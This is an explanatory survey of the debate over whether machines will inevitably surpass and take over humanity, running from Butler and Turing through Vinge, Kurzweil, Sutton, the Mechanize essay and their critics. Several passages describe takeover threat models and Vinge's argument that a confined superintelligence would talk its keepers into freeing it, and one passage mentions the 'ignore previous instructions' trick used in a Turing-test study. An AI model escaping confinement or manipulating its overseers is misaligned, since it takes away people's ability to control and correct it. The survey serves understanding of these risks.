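# Is It Inevitable That Machines Will Surpass Humanity and Take Over? The Critiques, and the Question of Human Development Alongside AI

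## What the claim says and who has made it

The thesis that machines will inevitably surpass humanity and take over combines three claims: that machines will exceed people in intellect, that power over the world will pass to them, and that nothing people decide can prevent it. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, stated the thesis in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and heads of AI companies have since held versions of it, though few have accepted all three claims.

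### The parts of the claim

Recent writers who say machines will surpass people in ability usually mean that someone will build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

The claim about power has two versions, takeover and the broader idea of succession. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes, by force or other means. In a succession, leading power passes from present humans to AI, or to humans who have augmented themselves with it, whether or not anyone resists. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that succession is coming.

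To say that a machine takeover is inevitable is to say that it will happen whatever people choose, even if they try options they will probably never try. This is a stronger claim than saying that takeover is very likely, and forecasters can easily confuse the two. Someone may put the chance of takeover at 95% because they think governments and companies will probably choose badly. On that view takeover is likely but not inevitable, since a better choice would give a different result.

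Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, sorts the experts' visions more finely, into six nested questions: whether a superintelligent machine is possible, whether humans will build it, whether its rise will be abrupt or gradual, whether a gradual rise will produce a global hegemon, whether that hegemon will be malevolent or benevolent, and how humans will relate to the machines if no hegemon appears. Because the questions are nested, the probabilities multiply, so a person who gives 80% to each of four successive steps (possible, built, dominant, malevolent) gives only 41% to the whole chain.

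Another premise, usually unstated, is that people's abilities, language and institutions stay fixed while machines improve. A prediction that machines will surpass humans needs an assumption about both. Dropping this static view of humans does not refute the thesis, because people could improve and still fall behind. But it makes the size of the gap an open question, and perhaps also the line between humans and machines.

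A critic can reject any one of these elements and keep the others. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lists this argument among the main forms of resistance to AI. A follower of Lucas denies that machines will surpass people, but can grant that a machine that did so would inevitably end up in charge. According to Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Eric Drexler, known for work on nanotechnology, agrees that superhuman machines are coming and threaten the human position. Drexler denies that they will take power, because he thinks people can confine them and use their results safely.

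The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected machines to improve themselves rapidly and thought the result could be deadly. It rejected inevitability because there would be no point in trying to intervene if the outcome were predetermined. The inventor Ray Kurzweil firmly believes in machine superiority but rejects the static premise. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he criticizes forecasters who follow a single trend "as if nothing else will change", and he expects people to merge with their machines.

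### Four senses of "inevitable"

In the strictest sense, an event is inevitable when the laws of nature and the present state of the world leave no alternative. The Sun, for example, will eventually run out of fuel. Hardly anyone argues that machine takeover is inevitable in this sense. Physics may well permit superintelligence, but that does not make it inevitable. Kurzweil comes closest to the strict claim. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people predict long-term technological change, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how he extends his "law of accelerating returns" back to the beginning of the universe and calls the coming transformation humanity's destiny.

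More often, "inevitable" means near certain on present trends. Fisher and Severini give the early example of the American historian Henry Adams, who worked from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration" and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The prediction failed, although progress in 2025 was fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that such arguments hold only if the trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. He thought both conditions likely but neither guaranteed. Trends in computing also result largely from decisions to spend money and do research, so extending the curve predicts what people will decide but does not show that they could not decide otherwise.

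A third meaning is that the event is certain in the long run, but at no particular date. If its chance in any year never falls below a fixed value p, the chance that it happens within n years is at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. If p is 1%, this minimum is 63% after one century and above 99% after five centuries. The argument fails if the yearly chance can shrink towards zero, as it might under a lasting prohibition or after industry collapses. Even if the argument holds, a delay of a hundred years would matter a great deal to the people who lived during it.

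Finally, an outcome may be certain only if some condition is met. Chalmers's case for superintelligence takes this form. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ as one roughly as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that and AI++ within decades more, in each case "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and Chalmers names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent the outcome, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

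Whether a conditional forecast amounts to a claim of inevitability depends largely on who controls the condition. Disinclination and prevention are things people can choose, so Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with their choosing against superintelligence. Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Whether it can happen is a fact about technology that people cannot choose. If it can, Vinge's claim implies that it will happen whatever people decide.

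### From Butler to Kurzweil

Butler wrote "Darwin among the Machines" four years after *On the Origin of Species* and signed it Cellarius. The letter, which appears in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life. It argues that usefulness to people drives the evolution of machines as natural selection drives that of animals, and that machines have developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than any animal has evolved. People keep adding to the machines' "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler predicted would one day be to machines what intellect has been to humans. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler thought this outcome was "simply a question of time", but expected the machines to rule kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

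Butler asserted that machines would surpass people and take power, and that this was certain in the long run. Much of the letter is playful (one passage imagines the "fertile union" of two steam engines). Yet Butler ends by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, which makes sense only if people can still choose. He adds that if anyone thinks this impossible, the impossibility proves that servitude has already begun. He also expected people to go on improving under machine rule, much as livestock do.

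In 1865 Butler treated machines as extra human limbs, but in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he returned to the danger that they would take over. Taylor and Dorin (2018) trace this change in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* and note that economics drives the evolution of machines in *Erewhon*. People breed better machines because they believe it serves their interest, and the machines live off people like parasites.

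Alan Turing had *Erewhon* in mind when he gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He observed that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, he thought it "probable" that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and said that we should expect them to take control "at some stage". He expected machines to surpass people and take control, but did not claim that people were helpless. In another remark that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he imagined keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He could evidently conceive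 of machines that were cleverer than people and still under their control.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism that most later versions of the claim rely on. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good said this would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress keeps speeding up. He called it only "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century, and none did.

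Good's view of who would hold power was close to the opposite of the takeover thesis. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that human survival depends on building one early. In his best-known sentence, he wrote that this machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. Vinge quotes the proviso, but Chalmers and Kurzweil both end the quotation just before it, which makes Good sound much surer of the outcome.

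Vinge came closest to asserting the whole claim. Fisher and Severini credit him with the first published statement, in 1983, that a technological singularity was inevitable. The singularity is the supposed point at which machine-driven change outruns human prediction or control. In the 1993 paper, written for a NASA symposium, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that people could not prevent it by choosing not to build such machines. Every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", he reasoned, so a law against building them merely ensures that someone else builds them first.

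He was almost as firm about power. He thought confining a machine was impractical, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. He expected built-in rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able, and competition would favour the unrestricted models.

Yet Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come, for instance if the critics of machine intelligence were right or if progress in hardware levelled off. He called it an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness, but added that people are "the initiators" and are free to set the starting conditions, as a small nudge can direct an avalanche. One route he recommended was amplifying human intelligence, so he did not assume that human abilities would stay the same.

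Kurzweil was just as sure that machines would surpass human ability, but he had a quite different view of who would hold power. He described his 1989 book as presenting a future "headed inevitably" toward machines that greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He argued from exponential growth, estimating that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the century would bring some twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of 2000. After the singularity, he wrote, there would be no distinction between human and machine, and so no separate humanity for machines to take power from. This report calls that succession by merger. Kurzweil also granted that the same powers would amplify people's destructive inclinations, and that the full story "has not yet been written".

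### A warning in conditional form

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent machines will kill everyone if anyone builds them. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, reads the book as the inevitability thesis in its bleakest form, in which research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines and these will inevitably kill everyone. The first half of that reading is wrong, because the book's claim is conditional. It implies that anyone who wants to avoid this outcome should avoid building the machines, which is something people choose to do.

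The condition is also narrower than the title suggests. One sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, states it as building superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. Yudkowsky and Soares do think it is possible to make a superintelligence pursue human goals. Adler explains in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they believe humanity could solve the problem with enough trial and error, but fear that the first failure will allow no second attempt.

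*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's companion website, likens the book's title to a shout at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison: "Don't drink that! You'll die!" It disclaims "complete certitude" but calls death by far the most likely result of rushing ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to stop all work that could produce superintelligence, and Soares told The Spectator that states should back it with military force. Vinge would have replied that bans only give someone else the lead. Both sides agree that machines could surpass people and would gain power as a result, but they disagree about whether governments can enforce a ban.

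### What company leaders were saying in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the heads of AI companies were using Vinge's word, "singularity", to describe the present. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Elon Musk had been saying much the same since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the term "the AI exponential", and his company said its model Claude was already helping to build more powerful AI and might soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

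Axios defines the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. That is a much weaker condition than change beyond human control, and a company can meet it while its staff remain in charge. None of these remarks is a claim that machines will take power. Altman had gone further on inevitability in 2021, when he called the technological future "unstoppable", as Fisher and Severini record. In August 2026 Axios reported that the industry had not yet reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure used to train the models.

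## The case that machines will inevitably succeed humans

Two versions of this argument appeared within weeks of each other in 2025. Richard Sutton argued that succession is inevitable, whether the successors are AIs or augmented humans. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, argued that humanity cannot choose which technologies it ends up with. Sutton's argument is broader, but he says little about why nobody could stop the process. The Mechanize founders try to explain why, using the history of invention.

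### Sutton's four premises

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In September 2025 he gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, and argued for succession from four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
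2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

The two premises about research support the claim that machines will surpass people. The claim that machines will also succeed people depends on the premise about resources and power; without it, people could own superintelligent machines as they own other tools. Sutton asserts that premise without further support, and critics dispute it. The claim that succession is inevitable depends on the lack of a common authority. A united humanity might decide against building superintelligence, but while people are divided, any group able to build it may go ahead.

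Sutton describes that division as a fact about the present, but the argument needs it to last until someone succeeds. Even if it does, people could break the chain by agreeing on this one technology, without agreeing on how to run the world. Sutton also thinks the division is good. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he urges people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and to seek decentralised cooperation. If central control were impossible, there would be little need to argue against it, though he may mean that a failed attempt would do harm.

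Sutton gives no date, so his claim is about the long run. It also does not depend on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He thinks these models mostly imitate what people say and have no real goals, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace them. Evidence that language models had reached a limit would therefore not refute his argument.

He calls all four premises "clear and sure to happen", and his conclusion is inevitable only if they are. As with Bess's nested questions, the probabilities multiply, so even if each premise is 95% likely, the conclusion is only 81% likely.

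Sutton's prediction covers augmented humans, so it could come true without a machine takeover if people who had extended their own minds with AI came to run the world. He told Patel that good and bad outcomes are both possible, that change should be voluntary, and that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. He himself takes pride in designed intelligence. He counts it as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life, because people will understand it and be able to redesign it, whereas parents produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works.

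Patel accepted every premise and still wanted to influence what kind of successor humanity gets. He compared this to raising children, since parents cannot plan their children's careers but can teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

### The Mechanize essay

In *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue more broadly that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the rough course of civilisation. They think people will end up with much the same inventions, in a similar order and by similar means, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare this course to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival.

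Every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on lens grinding. Strategy games draw these dependencies as a "tech tree", and the Mechanize founders hold that people discover this tree rather than design it. Their first evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. For AI, the founders' essay uses the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue to estimate that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

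The other evidence comes from isolated civilisations. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their society and his had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on grids, used the concept of zero, traded with currency, and had monarchs, nobles, tax officials and standing armies. The essay concludes that problems often have only one efficient solution, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

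Barnett and colleagues extend the argument from technology in general to AI. They argue that AI will assist workers only while its abilities are limited, and that it will then replace them, though many people hope it won't. Their example is cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner must still be in the room, so the number of people limits how many rooms can be cleaned. With fully autonomous robots, a company could clean a thousand rooms at once without employing anyone. Barnett and colleagues expect the same to happen in virtually every job, and expect any country that declines to adopt AI to fall far behind.

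They concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, but they deny that people can forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They base this partly on the spread of nuclear weapons. Their conclusion is only about work. Full automation would not by itself put machines in charge, because a thousand cleaning robots can still have a human owner.

### How strong the evidence for convergence is

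The writer Kevin Kelly had assembled more evidence in *What Technology Wants* (2010). In the chapter *Convergence*, he argues from three patterns: most inventions have several independent inventors, people on separate continents invented things in a similar order, and modern sequences of improvement are hard to stop or divert.

Kelly took the order of invention from a catalogue by the archaeologist John Troeng. It lists 53 prehistoric innovations, excluding agriculture, that arose independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and a third region made up of east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also made 22 of them. Kelly and a statistician found that the sequences correlated at 0.93 across the three regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 is a perfect match.

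These figures are high, but the catalogue contains only inventions that all three regions made, so it cannot be used to measure how often a region failed to make an invention that others made. Some of the order is also unavoidable, since nobody can make textiles without thread. And over a span from stone tools to metalwork, the sequences can agree closely even when regions made the same invention thousands of years apart. But Kelly also points to regularities with no obvious cause, such as rock art always preceding sewing, which are harder to explain away.

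His thesis is narrower than Mechanize's. He thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable, and cites historians who count 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. But he doesn't think the design of Edison's bulb was inevitable, because the more specific an idea becomes, the more it depends on people's choices, resources and luck. Applied to AI, this reasoning would make some kind of thinking machine inevitable but leave open how it learns, what goals it has and who runs it.

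Much of this literature goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. The chemist and philosopher Eric Scerri agrees. Scerri (2015), in *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery*, counts at least six independent discoverers of the periodic system. Merton, however, had only 264 cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples on a much larger scale with a measure called the disruption index:

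D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high D means later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it built on. When several papers displaced the same predecessor, Li and colleagues counted them as a multiple discovery. Among 12,564 influential and disruptive papers from 1900 to 2020, they found that breakthroughs came in groups. For instance, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both recast Gödel's incompleteness results.

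When two papers displace the same predecessor, this shows that they addressed the same problem, but not that either would have made the other unnecessary. The papers are also not always independent. For example, the study credits the double helix of DNA to Watson and Crick and separately to Franklin and Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen data from Franklin's laboratory. Similarly, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classes 64 of the 80 papers it examined as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of the 64, the same researchers had spread their findings over several publications.

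Lists of famous coincidences show that independent discovery happens, but not how often, so the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that also count the cases where it does not happen. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reports that a 1966 survey of academics implies a rival beats researchers to about 2.5% of their projects. The figure is 2.9% of proteins in structural biology, where a central databank records nearly every result, and about 0.02% for American patents. The same survey found that 63% of scientists had been beaten at least once in their careers. That is consistent with the 2.5% figure, because someone with a 2.5% chance of being beaten on each project has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once in forty projects.

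Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is a constant 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. Over a century, the chance that someone will have published it rises to 87–95%. So even fairly low rates of duplication are consistent with most discoveries being made eventually, but they also imply that the loss of one person can delay a discovery for decades.

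These rates are for ordinary research, and Clancy thinks duplication is more common for ideas that everyone can see will be important. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that a few problems attract far more discoverers than Merton had expected. He thought multiple discoveries would follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent chance events produce. AI is among the most crowded and most obviously important research problems, so the withdrawal of any single laboratory would probably delay it much less than the average rates suggest.

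### Wheels without carts

The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but built no carts. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, emphasizes this in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to Mechanize. Historians often attribute the absence of carts to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The Maya built a nearly straight raised road over sixty miles long but used no wheeled vehicles on it.

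The wheel partly supports both sides. The idea arose independently in the Americas, as convergence predicts, but people there did not use it for transport, and the Spanish brought carts to Mexico. Drago grants that the wheel was more efficient and concludes that either societies can choose their priorities or the best technology does not always get made. Roman builders had a durable concrete that later builders could not reproduce for nearly two thousand years. Many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas solved coordination problems without forming a state.

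Long gaps between possibility and invention are also a problem for the claim that invention quickly follows once the prerequisites exist. In Asterisk's *the universal tech tree*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who has charted over 1,550 technologies and the links between them, gives the hourglass as an example. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old and waterclocks are older, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. The maser, a forerunner of the laser, is a modern example. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily reposts, Brian Potter cites a historian's finding that the maser's scientific and technical predecessors existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them.

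Fortier-Dubois agrees with Mechanize that inventions depend on one another. He describes his chart as a directed acyclic graph, a network whose arrows run from earlier inventions to later ones and never form a loop. Such a graph only partly determines the order of invention, because some inventions do not depend on each other. Drago points out that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Suppose two independent lines of invention each have five steps that must happen in sequence. People could complete the ten steps in 252 different orders. The dependencies allow all of these orders, though incentives may favour some.

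Another reply is that a few people at a few moments can redirect history. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Had he reported it as real, a nuclear war might have followed. *human agency at stake*, an essay that answers this line of criticism, accepts that some people have outsized influence but argues that humanity will inevitably automate its work unless a cataclysm destroys it or throws it back to the Stone Age. This is a large exception, because Petrov's decision affected whether such a cataclysm would happen. On this view, automation was inevitable only if people like him chose well. His case is weaker evidence that people can keep an advanced civilisation while steering it away from one particular technology.

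### Whether anyone could refute "it would have come eventually"

A defender of convergence can answer the examples of the hourglass and the cart by saying that both eventually appeared. Drago objects that this reply cannot be refuted. He is right, because a prediction that people will eventually invent something sets no deadline. Although the invention would confirm the prediction, no delay, however long, could contradict it. Barnett and colleagues rely on this missing deadline when they call human cloning a genuine counterexample but reply that one generation is too short to judge by.

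Drago also accuses them of arguing in a circle, since they can dismiss any technology that people have declined to develop as not advantageous enough. They partly answer this by saying in advance which technologies people cannot resist, namely those that have no good substitute and quickly bring large advantages. Others could test this claim if it had a time limit, but it has none. The claim may still be true, but the historical record cannot establish it as firmly as "inevitable" suggests, and Kelly admits that indisputable proof would require running history again.

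The nearest substitute is to cut groups of scientists off from each other and see whether they make the same discoveries. The First World War partly did this. Clancy describes research showing that the share of citations going to enemy scientists' papers fell by 85% after the war began, and that the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year until it ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole fields that Americans had barely touched. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might be able to help before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

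These separations are evidence against the claim that people with similar knowledge will make the same discoveries at about the same time. They lasted years or decades, so they cannot show that either side would never have made the other's discoveries.

### When, and in whose hands

Besiroglu and Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, consider automation inevitable but do not expect it soon. Earlier in 2025 they expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, only after 2045, according to the episode description of Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They also thought an intelligence explosion implausible. Someone can therefore believe automation is inevitable while rejecting the intelligence explosion, the mechanism on which Good and Vinge relied.

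Drago thinks people's choices have already brought general intelligence decades closer. He cites Google's decision to publish the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and the donors who founded OpenAI without expecting a return. The Mechanize founders' figures for GPT-4 do not contradict this. They argue that GPT-4 followed from the available computing power, which they measure by Nvidia's revenue. That revenue depends on what customers decided to buy, so the computing power was partly a result of choices too.

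Convergence is even less useful for predicting who ends up with power. During the Second World War, six isolated teams of physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States found essentially the same formula for calculating whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. Kelly reports that four of the teams largely ignored it as mere theory, and that only one team built a bomb. The Aztecs and the Spanish had much in common in 1519, but only the Spanish had steel weapons, guns and ocean-going ships. This difference in timing looks small across 10,000 years, but it helped decide which of them ruled Mexico.

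*human agency at stake* treats automation as inevitable but leaves open where and how fast people will introduce it, and for whose benefit. It attributes most people's lack of influence to unequal ownership and calls for humanity as a whole to take control of the technologies it produces. This assumes that some group of people will be able to control the machines, and Sutton's premise about intelligence and power gives reason to doubt that.

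## Arguments that machines cannot surpass people

Sutton and the Mechanize founders assume that researchers will build machines as capable as people, then more capable ones. Several critics dispute this. If they are right, the thesis of inevitable takeover fails at its first step. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think nobody can model a mind well enough to build one. Erik Larson thinks machines lack a kind of reasoning that people use constantly. Iris van Rooij and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that learning to behave like a human would take too long. Kevin Kelly doubts that "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning.

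### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In 2020, Elon Musk said that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) presented the book as an argument that AI would never do so. The second edition (2025) leaves the core argument unchanged.

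Landgrebe and Smith start from the premise that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which together form a complex dynamic system. To reproduce that capability in software, engineers would need a mathematical model of the system that can run on a computer, either written as equations or trained on examples of the system's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith think equations fail because the parts of a complex system keep changing one another and the rules they follow. They think training also fails, because past examples are not a fair sample of what such a system will do next. According to World Brain No Experts' *Show Notes for Episode 3*, written for a podcast interview with Landgrebe, he concludes that language models can absorb surface regularities and produce persuasive language but cannot grasp meaning in open contexts.

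Conversation is their main example. Their earlier paper, *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), argued that a machine must master human dialogue to have general intelligence, and that no machine can master dialogue in full generality, though machines might cope in narrow settings.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one, so better mathematics could remove the obstacle. Another weak point is the assumption that engineers must model the brain to match what it does. A pocket calculator beats people at arithmetic without modelling how they do sums. Rough models can also be good enough. Forecasters usefully predict tomorrow's weather, although the atmosphere is a complex system that nobody can model exactly.

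### A test of conversation

Turing proposed a test of conversation in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass for the human. If the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

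They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B two kinds of instructions. The minimal version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background facts. The persona version also told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. For comparison, the researchers included OpenAI's GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators took each system for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

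| System | Overall | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa, persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| LLaMa, minimal | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 21 | 17 | 25 |

Interrogators in both groups judged GPT-4.5 with a persona, rather than the real person, to be the human significantly more often than chance. Experience with chatbots did not consistently help them identify the person. The prediction that machines could not hold a convincing conversation therefore failed, at least for short chats between strangers.

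Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they meant dialogue of every kind. The transcripts give them some support. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or used a known trick, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, but they seldom did either. Months of working together would be a much harder test than five minutes of chat. But strangers can raise any subject in five minutes, and Landgrebe expects language models to fail in this kind of open context.

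### Inference to the best explanation

Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, makes a more cautious claim in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He treats whether machines can ever match people as an open scientific question, and the myth in his title is the belief that they inevitably will.

He borrows a division of reasoning into three kinds from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If cars with flat batteries do not start, and this car's battery is flat, then this car will not start. Induction generalises from examples. If the car failed to start on ten frosty mornings, it will probably fail on the next one. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, works back from a result to a likely cause. If the car will not start, and a flat battery would explain that, then the battery is probably flat. Abduction is not logically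 valid, since an empty tank would also explain the failure. A person reasoning this way has to think of possible explanations, from an endless number, and judge which ones are worth pursuing.

In Larson's account, early AI programs made deductions from rules people wrote, while machine learning makes inductions from data. He argues that adding more rules or data will not turn either into abduction, and that nobody has a theory of how to automate abduction. If he is right, rapid progress with existing methods is not progress towards general intelligence.

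Mathematics provides a partial test. Checking a proof is deduction, but finding one means guessing which ideas might work. The Riemann hypothesis was among the hardest cases. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said his colleagues prized such problems because they were fairly sure that a solution would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

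On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Members of the Lean community confirmed within a day that the statement and the proof were correct. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances using some mathematics that he had not fully mastered.

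Six weeks before the Riemann proof, an OpenAI model proved a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, saw mostly familiar ideas in that earlier proof and thought that people might have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, his first impression of the Riemann proof was that it was completely different.

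Larson could point out that Lean checks each step automatically, so a machine can try thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail, whereas a doctor or a detective has no such check. But a proof checker can only reject bad steps, not propose good ones, and even a short proof allows so many possible next steps that blind guessing would never finish. Claude's training, which Larson would class as induction, enabled it to make guesses good enough to complete the proof. Larson predicted that such training could not produce the kind of guesses that abduction requires. That prediction failed in mathematics, although a person still chose the overall approach. He may well be right that nobody has a theory of abduction, but engineers seem to have produced some of the ability without one.

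The proof does not show that people had reached their limit on this problem. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared the work with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still working through the draft.

### A proof that learning is intractable

The most precise argument comes from the cognitive and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human-like behaviour can exist. But they argue that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

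They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. A string of n binary digits describes the situation, so n measures how complex situations can be. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set that people might show in situation s. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

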